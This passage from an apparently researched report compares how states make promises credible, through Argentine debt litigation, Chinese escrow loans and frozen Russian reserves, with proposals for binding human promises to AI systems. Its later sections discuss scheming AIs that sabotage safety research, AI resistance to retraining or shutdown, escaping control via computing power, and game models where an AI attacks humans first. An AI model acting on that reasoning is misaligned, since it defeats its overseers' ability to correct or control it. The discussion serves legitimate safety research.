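2. In 2012 he ordered that whenever Argentina paid what was due on the new bonds, it must also pay NML and the other plaintiffs everything they were owed, about $1.3 billion.
3. His order covered anyone who helped to make the payments, including Bank of New York Mellon, which passed Argentina's money on to the holders of the new bonds.
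4. In June 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal. Argentina sent the bank $539 million for the new bonds, the bank could not pass it on, and at the end of July Argentina was in default again.

The court could not seize money from Argentina's treasury, but it could give orders to a bank that Argentina needed. Its order raised P by turning a dispute with a few funds into a default on nearly all the country's foreign bonds.

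Even so, Argentina refused to settle, fearing that holders of the new bonds could then claim the same terms under a clause that expired at the end of 2014. It also passed a law to move payments to Buenos Aires, a step Griesa ruled was in contempt of court. Argentina settled only after Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015, and in 2016 it paid holdouts more than $10 billion. Congress repealed the lock law, and that April the country sold $16.5 billion of new bonds abroad.

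The creditors who refused to compromise did very well, but they waited about fifteen years, and it took Macri's election to end the case. He wanted foreign credit more than his predecessor had, so the same penalty put more pressure on him. Meanwhile, creditors who had accepted the earlier offer went unpaid through no fault of their own. The method has also become harder to repeat. Borrowers rewrote the equal-ranking clause, and Griesa himself ruled in December 2016 that failing to pay one group of creditors does not by itself breach it. Most new bonds also let a large majority of holders accept a restructuring that binds all of them.

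### From oil sale to creditor

A lender that already holds the borrower's money relies less on courts to enforce repayment. Collateral is property that a lender may take if the borrower does not pay, and an escrow account is a bank account that releases money only on agreed conditions. In the nineteenth century, many governments pledged customs revenue to their bondholders, but the governments kept the money and creditors rarely obtained it. Chinese state lenders have avoided this problem by routing pledged revenue through accounts outside the borrower's country.

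*How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) examined 620 such loans to governments and public companies in 57 developing countries between 2000 and 2021. The loans totaled $418 billion, 46 percent of China's lending of this kind. Where the researchers could identify the bank holding the account, that bank was in China for 79 percent of the loans, and for 74 percent it was one of the two state policy banks that had made the loan. *How China Lends* (2021), by several of the same researchers, compared 100 Chinese loan contracts with 142 from other lenders. Nearly 30 percent of the Chinese contracts required a special account, while only three of the other 142 included any collateral.

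A $2 billion loan agreement that Angola signed with China Eximbank, a state bank, in March 2004 became the model for many later ones. The money moves as follows:

1. Sonangol, Angola's state oil company, ships oil to Unipec, a Chinese state-owned buyer, under a contract that runs for several years.
2. Each quarter Unipec pays for the oil into an account at China Eximbank, so the money never passes through Angola.
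3. The bank takes the interest and principal due that quarter.
4. It keeps enough in the account to cover two quarterly payments.
5. It sends any surplus to Angola's central bank. If the balance is too low, the central bank must top it up.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Angola owes $40 million a quarter, so the account must hold $80 million.

| In millions of dollars | Normal quarter | Poor quarter | Angola sells the oil elsewhere |
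|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at the start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Unipec pays in | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| The bank takes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Balance left | 140 | 60 | 40 |
| The bank sends to Angola | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Angola must add | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The last column shows how the government can still break the promise. It can order Sonangol to sell to somebody else, or pass a law requiring exporters to bring their earnings home, and then refuse to top up the account. The bank can pay itself once more in the following quarter, which empties the account. If Angola owed $1 billion at the start, it still owes $920 million, leaving interest aside. The account therefore protects the lender for six months. After that, the lender depends on what else Angola would lose, such as a large customer and future Chinese loans.

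Still, the account makes default a much more deliberate act. A finance ministry that is short of money can normally default by not paying. With the account in place, the lender gets paid unless officials break an export contract and redirect tankers, which the lender would notice at once.

### How the accounts have performed

Angola's later experience shows that such accounts can be effective but can also burden the borrower. In 2015 it agreed to borrow $15 billion from China Development Bank and to keep about $1.5 billion in a reserve account. By the end of 2020 it was struggling to pay. The lender postponed three years of principal payments and let Angola use the reserve for interest, on condition that Angola refilled the account by 2023, which it did. Principal payments resumed that year and worsened a sharp economic downturn. In 2024 Angola's president said that he would not sign another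 oil-backed loan with China.

Kenya promised to keep $500 million in two accounts for a railway loan once repayments began. In June 2022 the accounts held $193 million in total, and the one meant for paying the lender held $37,357. Gelpern and colleagues found no sign that the lender, China Eximbank, had demanded early repayment or used any other contractual remedy. The accounts were at a Kenyan bank that the government regulated and partly owned, so the lender had less control than usual. In 2018 Ghana pledged income from refined bauxite for up to $2 billion of roads and other public works. It had no refinery and has not built one, and there is no public evidence that anybody put money in the deal's account.

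These cases suggest that an account protects a lender best when the revenue already exists and the bank is abroad. They can't show how much such an account reduces the risk of default, and the study does not estimate it. A simple comparison of default rates would be misleading because Chinese lenders ask for collateral more often in risky countries.

Such accounts also bind people who never agreed to them. Uganda's parliament approved a loan for Entebbe airport in July 2015. That December the government signed an escrow agreement without going back to parliament, and the loan contract gave the lender first claim on all the airport's revenue, including what it had earned before the project. Uganda's auditor general later criticised the terms. A later government has less reason to respect a promise its predecessor hid from the legislature, so secrecy may raise G over time even as the account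 raises C.

### Guarantors and arbitrators

An outsider can promise to pay if the government does not, instead of holding money. When the World Bank guarantees a loan, the government also promises to reimburse the Bank for anything it pays out. A government that fails to pay the private lender then owes the Bank. Most governments try hard to avoid falling behind with the Bank, because it lends to countries in crises when few others will.

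A guarantee covers only what its contract specifies. In 1999 the World Bank guaranteed a series of Argentine bonds, one $250 million instalment at a time. When Argentina paid an instalment, the guarantee moved to the next. Argentina missed the instalment due in October 2002, during the collapse that followed the end of its currency board, and the Bank paid the bondholders. Argentina did not reimburse the Bank within the sixty days the contract allowed, so the guarantee on the remaining bonds lapsed and their holders joined the other unpaid creditors.

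In an investment treaty, two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly, and an investor that believes it has been treated unfairly can go to arbitrators instead of the host state's courts. More than 150 countries have agreed to enforce awards made under the rules of the World Bank's arbitration centre as if they were final judgments of their own courts, though the immunity that protects state property from seizure still applies.

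CMS, an American company that had invested in Argentine gas pipelines, won an award of $133 million in 2005 because Argentina had broken a promise to calculate tariffs in dollars. Argentina did not pay, and in 2012 the United States withdrew trade preferences from it over this and another unpaid award. The following year Argentina settled with five companies at a discount of about a quarter. The award established what Argentina owed, but much of the penalty for not paying came from the investors' home government, which had its own reasons for acting.

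Governments can also agree to withdraw an investment treaty's protection, because the investor is not a party to the treaty. Many treaties protect existing investments for ten or twenty years after one state pulls out. In 2018 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that arbitration between investors and states under treaties between member states conflicted with EU law. Two years later, 23 member states agreed to end their treaties with each other and cancel the clauses that extended protection for existing investments.

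### The Chad–Cameroon pipeline

In the late 1990s a group of oil companies led by Exxon wanted to pump oil from southern Chad through a pipeline to the coast of Cameroon. The project cost about $4 billion, of which the World Bank lent the two governments less than $100 million. The companies wanted the Bank involved because they thought Chad was less likely to cheat a project backed by the country's main lender. The Bank wanted assurance that Chad, one of the world's poorest countries, would not spend the money on weapons.

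Chad gave that assurance in a January 1999 law. The companies would pay royalties and dividends into an account at Citibank in London. Ten percent would go into a fund for future generations. Of the rest, 80 percent would go to priorities such as health, schools and roads, 5 percent to the region that produced the oil, and 15 percent to the government's general budget. A committee that included members from outside the government had to approve the spending.

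Chad began exporting oil in October 2003. In December 2005, as rebels gathered in the east, its parliament abolished the fund for future generations, added security to the list of priorities and doubled the share for the general budget to 30 percent. The World Bank suspended its loans in January 2006, and Citibank blocked the London account. President Idriss Déby then threatened to stop the oil. In July the two sides agreed that Chad would devote 70 percent of its budget to reducing poverty, but the government kept buying arms. In September 2008 it paid off the $65.7 million it still owed the Bank for the project, and the Bank withdrew.

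The World Bank had the same problem as the factory in the first section. Before construction, Chad needed the Bank's approval to get a pipeline, so the Bank could ask for almost anything. Once the pipeline was built, the Bank could only threaten to call in a small loan and refuse new ones. By 2008 Chad was earning more than $1 billion a year from oil, so it could buy its way out of the agreement with less than a month's oil revenue.

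The London account did give the Bank some power, since Chad came back to negotiate after the account was blocked. But it held only a few months' income, and Déby could stop the oil that filled it. The Bank's position was also weaker than China Eximbank's in Angola because the money was not for the Bank. The Bank was enforcing a promise to Chad's poor, who had no claim on the account and could not sue. It had to weigh that promise against the companies' wish to keep pumping and Western governments' wish to keep Déby in power. An enforcer with several aims may settle for less than the people it is protecting would.

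### Russia's reserves

A party that keeps its wealth abroad has to trust whoever holds it, as well as worry that the government making the promise will break it. Before 2022 Russia's central bank kept much of its reserves in European bonds, many of them at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and its allies immobilised about €300 billion of the bank's reserves worldwide. Russia still owns them but can't move or spend them.

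Euroclear holds €204 billion of the Russian state's assets, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026), although Fakti.bg's *“Euroclear”: Russian assets affect confidence in the EU* gives a figure of about €185 billion. Euroclear is not allowed to pay out the cash from maturing bonds, so it invests it. This earned €3.6 billion in roughly the first nine months of 2026, and since July 2024 Euroclear has passed €8 billion of such earnings to the EU to support Ukraine. The Commission argues that the earnings do not belong to Russia. Russia would call the arrangement evasion, in the sense used earlier, because the EU has taken the income without changing the central bank's title to the assets.

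The EU used to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so one member could have ended it. In December 2025 it made the freeze indefinite under a procedure that doesn't require unanimity. The same month, its leaders failed to agree on lending the frozen cash to Ukraine and borrowed €90 billion instead. Belgium had led the opposition because it feared that a court might one day order repayment, and it wanted the other members to promise to share the bill, however large. But it could not be sure that future governments in 26 other countries would keep that promise, which is a small version of the problem this report examines.

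*EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that ministers have since reopened the question of seizing Russian assets, in an August letter that accepted that no member state should bear undue financial risk. On 18 November the Commission proposed to lend Ukraine another €45 billion, and the next day the European Parliament heard a proposal to move the assets from Euroclear to an EU custodian. Euroclear's Edwin De Pauw told the hearing that no plan yet covered how member states would absorb the risk, according to Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*. A Commission official said the money would stay frozen until Russia ends the war, pays compensation and no longer poses such a threat.

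In May a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.2 trillion roubles, about $225 billion, according to Soha's *Uỷ ban châu Âu tiết lộ số tiền thu về*, which draws partly on Russia's state news agency. Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, reports in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) that in September the central bank challenged the EU rule that stops it from recovering the money.

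Each side also holds some of the other's property. In 2024 Russia's securities depository took $3 billion from European investors' accounts to compensate Russians whose money the EU had frozen. Kyiv Independent's *The EU loophole Russia is using to free its oligarchs from sanctions* describes how Belgium then let Euroclear repay its own customers from frozen accounts of private Russian investors. Holding each other's property is supposed to deter both sides, but most of the people who lost money here did not make the decisions.

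European governments regard the freeze as a lawful response to an illegal invasion, and they may well be right, but it shows that reserves held abroad are safe only while the host government chooses to leave them alone. De Pauw warned that seizing them would frighten other investors away from Europe. Euroclear has an interest in saying so, since it would face the claims. The freeze alone did not obviously have that effect, as the euro's share of the world's reserves stayed near 20 percent over the next three years. Outright confiscation would be a larger step, and fear of the consequences is probably one reason the EU has not taken it.

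### Finding an outsider

Enemies have occasionally agreed on a third party to hold assets for them. In January 1981 Iran was holding 52 American hostages, and the United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets. Neither side would release what it held until the other did. With Algeria as intermediary, the United States moved nearly $8 billion into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The central bank released the money once Algeria had confirmed that the hostages had left Iran. Part of it went to repay Iran's bank loans. Another $1 billion later went into an account in the Netherlands to pay American companies that won claims against Iran before a new tribunal in The Hague.

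Iran promised to refill that account whenever it fell below $500 million. It stopped doing so in the 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had broken its obligation. By then American claimants had received more than $2 billion. The exchange of hostages for money worked because it was over within hours, while the claims account worked for as long as it did because the money was already in it.

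Algeria, Britain and the Netherlands had no strong reason to cheat either side. Outsiders sometimes do have a stake in the outcome, and their own governments can change the rules. When an American bank won its case against Costa Rica in the 1980s, the United States government pressed it to settle on the same terms as the other creditors. In 2000 Elliott used a Belgian court order to stop a payment Peru was making through Euroclear, and Peru quickly paid Elliott about $58 million. Belgium later passed a law protecting payments through Euroclear from such orders. In 2010 Britain barred lawsuits against poor countries receiving debt relief, and the UN Security Council protected Iraq from creditors after 2003. These decisions were made for good reasons, but each removed a remedy that a creditor might have relied on.

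The counterparty therefore has to apply the inequality to both the government that makes the promise and the outsider who is supposed to enforce it. Two outsiders in different countries are safer than one if their interests differ, just as a second chamber helps only if a different party controls it. A foreign court, an escrow bank and a guarantor add little if all three would give way to the same pressure. Russia spread its reserves across several countries and currencies, but most of the holders were allies of one another, so they froze the reserves within days. If humans held an AI system's assets for it and every government came to see the system as a threat, it would be in a worse position than Russia, because no human institution would be outside the dispute.

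## Proposals for making human promises to AI systems binding

An AI system that bargains with humans can't easily find a neutral outsider to hold its assets. Some researchers propose giving AI systems legal rights. Others propose making promises through people the systems trust, paying the systems immediately, or building the promises into machines. Most of these proposals adapt devices that states already use, so the history of those devices suggests where the proposals might fail.

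### Rights to trade and own property

Peter Salib sets out his full case for giving AI systems contract and property rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), written with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They would also let AI systems sue people who harm them. Their reason is human safety, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

Companies currently own their AI systems. If a system's goals overlap 40 percent with the company's, it is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap 80 percent, so the company has reason to retrain the system or switch it off. A system that foresees this has reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to act first.

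The 2024 draft of Salib and Goldstein's article sorts AI systems by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, such as GPT-4, whatever its goals are. A high-power system could easily destroy humanity and might need nothing from it. Their model covers the wide range in between, where a system has some chance of escaping control but would run a real risk in an all-out fight. The draft gives these payoffs:

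| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack here means any attempt to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes retraining the system. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each of them 3,000. The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on how they rank. If a one-sided attack were worth less than 3,000, peace could hold by itself as long as each side expected the other not to attack.

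A law that threatens AI systems with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted would, on its own, do a little better. In the model, humans then put the AI to work for them but treat it less harshly, so they get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI would accept this, since rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But every improvement in the AI's treatment lowers the humans' payoff, so the AI knows they would gain by reversing it.

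This arrangement is also fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI needs more than 1,000 to stay obedient, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer using the AI over leaving it alone, so no division of 3,999 satisfies both.

Trade creates new value instead of dividing what exists. In the draft's example, each exchange, perhaps of computing power for a vaccine, is worth 3 to each side, and courts make it unprofitable to take the goods without paying. An attack yields 5,000, far more than a single exchange, but it ends all trade, and 1,667 exchanges would earn each side 5,001.

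Courts would enforce only these small contracts. Salib and Goldstein concede that humans and AIs could not credibly sign a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue". Peace would have to depend on each side's interest in continuing to trade.

In the inequality G < C + P, their proposal therefore works mainly through P, the penalty for a breach, much as the hope of future loans is supposed to make states repay their debts. It has the same gaps. Cole and Kehoe found that a relationship protects a debt only if it lasts, and here too each side compares the 5,000 with the value of future trade. The draft omits discounting, the lower value people put on later gains, and says that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth a fraction d less than the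 one before, all future exchanges are worth 3/d in total, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06 percent. That allows a discount of about 20 percent a year with one exchange a day, but only 0.7 percent with one a month. Billions of contracts would easily meet this condition, but a serious risk that politicians will soon end the trade also counts as a discount.

Bulow and Rogoff argued that a state able to save abroad doesn't need its lenders' goodwill. Their objection also applies here, because humans who can retrain an AI system, or build another that works without pay, don't need its goodwill. Mutual attack also remains stable in the combined game, since a side that expects an attack should still attack first. The draft cites an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The result is encouraging about people,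 but neither group in the experiment could rewrite the other's goals.

A later legislature could repeal these rights. A constitutional clause might be safer, but judges would still decide whether an AI system counts as a person under it.

### A foundation with trustees

A deal might be possible before any legislature acts. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers schemers, AI systems that hide their misalignment and strategically pursue their own goals. An "early" schemer has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining substantial control of the future. It also expects its developer to replace it soon, perhaps with a system that has different goals.

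The developer would give a foundation money earmarked for the AI system's interests. In return, the system would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security holes. Trustees would represent the system and help it choose how to spend the money, as long as the spending was legal and did not endanger humanity. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking saved records to see whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

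Stastny and colleagues illustrate what both sides could gain:

| Chance of dominating the future | Humans | Early AI | Later AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI cooperates | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Early AI sabotages | 50% | 1% | 49% |

Suppose each side cares only about its expected share of the future. Humans could promise the early AI up to 44 percent of what they win and still come out ahead, since 56 percent of 90 is slightly more than 50. The AI gives up a 1 percent chance of dominance. If it thinks that humans will pay with probability q, it should accept when

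0.9 × 0.44 × q > 0.01,

or when q is above about 2.5 percent. On these figures a promise can be quite doubtful and still be worth accepting. But a very large offer may be less believable because of its size, as Stastny and colleagues point out.

The foundation resembles an independent agency, since it gives the decision to people who don't share the developer's temptation. Its obvious weakness is capture, because someone has to appoint the trustees and their successors. A beneficiary can normally take a dishonest trustee to court, but an AI system can't. American states have addressed this problem in trusts for pets by letting a named person enforce the trust on the animal's behalf. Judges still make the final decision, and in 2008 a New York judge cut Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog from $12 million to $2 million.

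A legislature could also dissolve the foundation. Removing the protection of Hungary's foundations required a two-thirds majority, but only ordinary law would protect an AI system's foundation, so a simple majority could dissolve it.

One commenter on the proposal compared it to negotiating with terrorists and announcing the policy in advance. The reply was that refusing to pay ransom helps because it discourages kidnappers from making threats, whereas people who already face a misaligned system are better off if it offers a deal. That seems right for a system whose goals are already fixed. A standing offer might still tempt well-behaved systems to claim to be schemers, so Stastny and colleagues suggest paying only systems that are scheming and able to help.

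### Promises by named people

An AI system might reasonably doubt that human courts would enforce its rights against humans. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, sets out a scheme, developed from a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, in which it doesn't need any rights:

1. The AI names people whom it trusts to keep a promise that no court would enforce.
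2. The company signs an ordinary contract with each of them. The person publicly recommends that AIs work for the company, and the company pays the person if the AI behaves as agreed and would spend the money acceptably.
3. Each person promises the AI to spend the money as it asks.

If the company refuses to pay, the named people can sue for breach of contract. Only the final step depends on trust. Nardo's list of examples includes the philosopher Toby Ord and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. An AI would probably want people from several countries.

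Spreading the money among people works better than relying on a succession of governments. When ten governments in turn must keep a promise, one breach can end it. If ten people each hold a tenth of the money and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping the promise, the AI can expect to receive 80 percent of the money on average and is very unlikely to lose everything. This assumes that they decide independently, but a court ruling that such contracts are against public policy, or a law taxing the payments away, would affect everyone in that country at once. The named people may also die before the money is due, since Nardo would not hand over large resources until humanity is secure against catastrophe.

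Commenters raised other difficulties. One was that a prominent researcher who feels indebted to an AI system gives it a way to influence people, and which people it wins over might depend on how well it can manipulate them. One commenter suspected that no major government would tolerate the arrangement. Another pointed out that the AI can't easily tell whether the company signed the contracts.

Ulysses relied on his crew to keep their word, and Nardo now thinks that most of the credibility will likewise come from particular people's habit of keeping theirs, rather than from any legal or cryptographic mechanism.

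### Making a real offer look real

Developers control what an AI system remembers and sees, and they often put it in invented situations to study its behaviour. They can also implant false beliefs by training it on thousands of fabricated documents. If a developer stages 99 fake deals for every real one, a system with no other evidence should give any offer a 1 percent chance of being real, which is below the 2.5 percent it needs in the example above.

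In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden proposes three policies that a company could adopt separately or together:

- No deception about deals: the company tells the truth in negotiations and does not stage false ones.
- An honesty string: the company picks a piece of text, announces it, and never lies to the AI in any conversation that contains it. The company also filters the text out of customers' messages, so that outsiders can't misuse it.
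- Compensation: if a system helps humans at its own expense, the company later makes up the loss, especially where someone had deceived the system. The company keeps the model and its records so that investigators can work out what it owes.

These policies would prevent the company from studying how a system responds to a deal that nobody means to honour. Finnveden would still allow other deceptions, such as fake opportunities to seize power, which test whether a system would take them.

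A public honesty string, which a company promises to include only in true messages, is a simple rule of the kind Kydland and Prescott recommended, but it works only if the other party can detect a breach. An AI system can't check whether the last hundred messages with the string were true. The company therefore risks little by lying unless employees, journalists or later AI systems expose it. It could quickly abandon the policy by using the string in a false message, or by training the next model to trust a different string. A digital signature might help if the model could verify it unaided, but every method Finnveden knows of relies on outside tools, which the company could tamper with.

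A system that does AI research inside the company may be harder to fool. It needs accurate beliefs about the field to be useful, so it should know which evidence is hard to fake. Nardo suggests that a company could fake an email from a trusted person more easily than a video call, though advances in video generation are narrowing that gap. Systems with more contact with the outside world can check more for themselves but are harder for humans to monitor.

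### Paying at once

Compensation that an AI system receives immediately does not depend on a later government to honour it. The developer might let the system use computing power today, or donate to a charity the system chooses. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish tried a small version of this in January 2025, when they offered a Claude model a way to object to its training, along with money for causes of its choice.

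States have sometimes been able to pay up front instead of promising future payments. If India had paid its princes a lump sum in 1950 instead of an annual allowance, Parliament would have had no allowance to abolish in 1971, though it could have taxed whatever was left of the lump sum.

Money in a bank account is reversible in this sense. The law does not let an AI system own the account, so the company, the bank or a court could take the balance. The system also could not count on the mutual defence in Weingast's model, because most humans would probably think that taking an AI's savings posed little risk to their own.

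Quick payment works best when humans can also check quickly what they are buying. They can examine evidence that a system is misaligned straight away, but they may need years to tell whether it held back in its safety research. If they pay before they can check, they take on the risk, previously borne by the AI, that the other side won't perform. Small payments also suit systems that want something small and soon. A system that wants lasting influence would prefer a great deal of computing power, which it might use to escape control.

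Paying at once also avoids much of the problem of who has authority to promise, because the payer needs only to own what it hands over. The company's board or a judge could still stop the payment before it is made. By contrast, nobody alive today has the authority to give away 44 percent of the future. An outside safety group can't promise Claude that Anthropic, the company that makes it, won't retrain it. Anthropic could promise that, but it can't bind the government or a future owner, and it could train its systems to refuse offers from outsiders. A national government has wider authority, but its successors may disown what it agrees to.

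### Code and locks

A smart contract is a program on a shared computer network that pays out once its conditions are met, without anyone's further approval. As with Argentina's currency board, anyone can test the promise. Someone could fund a smart contract to pay for an AI system's computing year after year.

The people who run the network can still change the rules. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, and drained about $50 million in ether. The fund's code permitted the withdrawals. About five weeks later most of the network's operators switched to new software that moved the money back, while a minority kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic. Recovering the money was popular, but an AI system would notice that the operators overrode the code when enough of them wanted to, and it could expect less sympathy than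 the fund's investors received.

A program also can't determine on its own whether an AI system sabotaged its work. Some person or organisation has to report that, and whoever reports it can decide the outcome without changing the code. Contracts that depend only on the date avoid this problem, but they can't make payment conditional on good behaviour.

Hardware can enforce a rule for a fixed term. In the 1870s American banks began fitting time locks to their vaults because robbers were kidnapping cashiers. Nobody, including the manager, could open the door until the clock ran down. A chip might likewise be designed so that, for three years, it runs only programs signed with the AI system's own key.

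Suppose, with invented figures, that the chips could earn humans 100 million over those three years. Without the lock, a government that broke its promise could seize the chips and earn that money. With the lock, it could only unplug them and save perhaps 10 million in electricity. The lock therefore works mainly by reducing G, the gain from breaking the promise. It would not help if the government wanted to stop the AI, since unplugging the chips would do that.

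Whoever controls the power supply could release the lock, and so could the manufacturer if it kept a key for software updates. A well-equipped laboratory might also get inside the chip. Chips become outdated within a few years, so keeping a promise for decades would require people to install new locked ones repeatedly.

### Ruling out the breach in advance

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about governments, but an AI system that has to live with a stronger humanity faces much the same question as those rivals.

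They find that a state proves little by spending money in advance, because an aggressive state would also pay, wait until it was strong enough, and then attack. The state has to face a penalty when it breaks the promise, and in their model that penalty must exceed the value of dominance (G < C + P, with C at zero). Public anger is unlikely to reach that level, since American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy and would presumably care even less about a promise to a machine.

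A "foreclosure guarantee" would remove the option itself. The United States might build AI systems that could not design decisive new weapons, or that refused to do so even on the government's orders. Like an unamendable clause, the guarantee would make C infinite on paper. Patell and Guest see several ways in which it could fail:

- Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably.
- Rivals would have to inspect the known systems and also satisfy themselves that there were no secret ones.
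- Ordinary scientific research might produce a weapon even if the AI refused to design one.
- A system that kept the rule might help to build a successor that did not.

The last of these is the same weakness that lets a government escape an unamendable clause by writing a new constitution.

They also consider machines that respond to a breach. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Under "automatic degradation", a first strike would trigger the loss of the attacker's own assets, perhaps by cutting power to its military data centres. Both depend on sensors that neither side can fool. A rule about where a weapon may operate is easier to enforce than one about who started the war, because the machine only has to determine its own position.

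Patell and Guest compare automatic degradation with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which had a clause that, once triggered, would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The procedure ran automatically, but governments still had to enforce the sanctions, and Russia and China refused to recognise them.

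They also suggest keeping American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. The United States could use the chips remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. This is a form of escrow, which the host could continue or end. The United States could get around any of these arrangements by building new weapons or data centres that they don't cover, though rivals might notice.

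Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible, or whether America would abuse it. The promise then has to make rivals only somewhat more confident, and last only until the balance of power changes. An AI system may have similar doubts about humans, but fewer ways to resolve them. Rival states have their own spies and satellites, while an AI system would probably have to inspect human arsenals through instruments that humans had built.

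### Institutions run by AI

Even if a promise is never repealed, commitment to it can drift as ageing officials hand over to people who never made it. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, could prevent this. Computers can store an exact record of an institution's goals and correct copying errors almost indefinitely. AI officials could interpret the record in new situations, and the institution could check their decisions against preserved copies of the original officials. If the institution also controlled enough force to stop rebels and outside attackers, it might pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

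Applied to a promise, this would be an independent agency run by AI officials who never retire, never want a job in the next government and never need to win an election. It could keep paying an AI counterparty long after everyone had forgotten the reason for the promise. However, the claim is about what may become technically possible. It assumes that someone can first give the AI officials the intended goals, and that the institution is strong enough to defeat every challenger, which no state has ever been.

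Constitutional history gives some reason to worry about what would happen if an enforcer of this kind succeeded, because one built in 1861 to uphold the Corwin Amendment would still be protecting slavery today.

If a later parliament could retrain the enforcer, the AI counterparty would again have to judge whether future parliaments would keep the promise. Making the enforcer impossible to retrain would require its designers to get its goals right at the first attempt. Patell and Guest note that many researchers regard the ability to change an AI system's goals as a basic safeguard against accidents, and humans would have to give up that safeguard to make the promise permanent.

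## What changes when the other party is far more capable

A bondholder can sue a state but can't conquer it. An AI system far more capable than humans might be able to, so it would compare any human promise with what it could take. If it could take everything at no risk, even a promise certain to be kept would be worth little to it.

Human promises matter to a far more capable AI if humans can still hurt it, for instance by cutting the power to its data centres, or if it needs something they supply, such as chips or repair crews. They also matter if humans may later catch up, perhaps by learning to control such systems. In that case the AI has to predict what humans will do once they catch up, much as a creditor has to predict what the next government will do.

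### Bargaining while power shifts

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why states fight when war destroys wealth that they could have divided. One of his answers is that neither side trusts the other to keep to the division. He compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help either, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

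This problem is worse when attacking first gives a larger advantage. Suppose an AI system would win 70 percent of the time if it struck first and 40 percent of the time if humans did. There is then a division that neither side would gain by attacking to change only if the two sides' combined harm from fighting is worth more than 30 percent of what is at stake. Fearon doubts that states often face this problem in its extreme form, since even the leaders of 1914 did not reason that way. But an attempt to shut down an AI system, or an AI's attempt to escape, could be over much faster than a war.

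Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces this and several other causes of war to shifts in power. Two parties divide an output every year and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Among the possible reasons, Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another". Either party can use force to lock in a share for good, but doing so destroys part of the output. If party 1 is growing stronger, peace breaks down when

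δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each party could lock in by force in year t. B is the value of all output from that year on, and δ is the weight both parties give to next year compared with this one. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the parties would save by not fighting. If the shift exceeds the saving, one party does better by fighting, even though both know exactly how strong the other is.

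In an example with invented figures, output is 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so B is 10. A war would destroy a fifth of everything and give the rest to the winner. Humans have an 80 percent chance of beating the AI today, so fighting now gives them an expected 0.8 × 0.8 × 10, or 6.4. To avoid war, the AI can offer them all of this year's output, but for later years it can credibly promise only what it could not take back by force.

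| AI's chance of winning from next year on | What the AI could then lock in | Most it can credibly promise humans today | What humans can lock in today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.2 | 7.12 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 4.96 | 6.4 |

In the last row, humans attack, even though a binding promise from the AI would have left both sides better off. Powell's inequality also predicts an attack, because the shift of 3.44 is larger than the 2 that peace would save.

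A slower shift can prevent the war. If the AI's chance of winning took five years to climb from 20 to 70 percent, humans would wait, because they could keep all the output in the meantime and would end up with about 6.7. But the more patient humans are, the slower the shift has to be. If they valued next year's output at 99 percent of this year's, they would wait only if the climb took at least 44 years.

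Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the rising side in these models wants peace while it grows, although they also note that Germany and Japan went to war while still weak and rising. An AI's good behaviour while it is weak is therefore little evidence of what it will do later.

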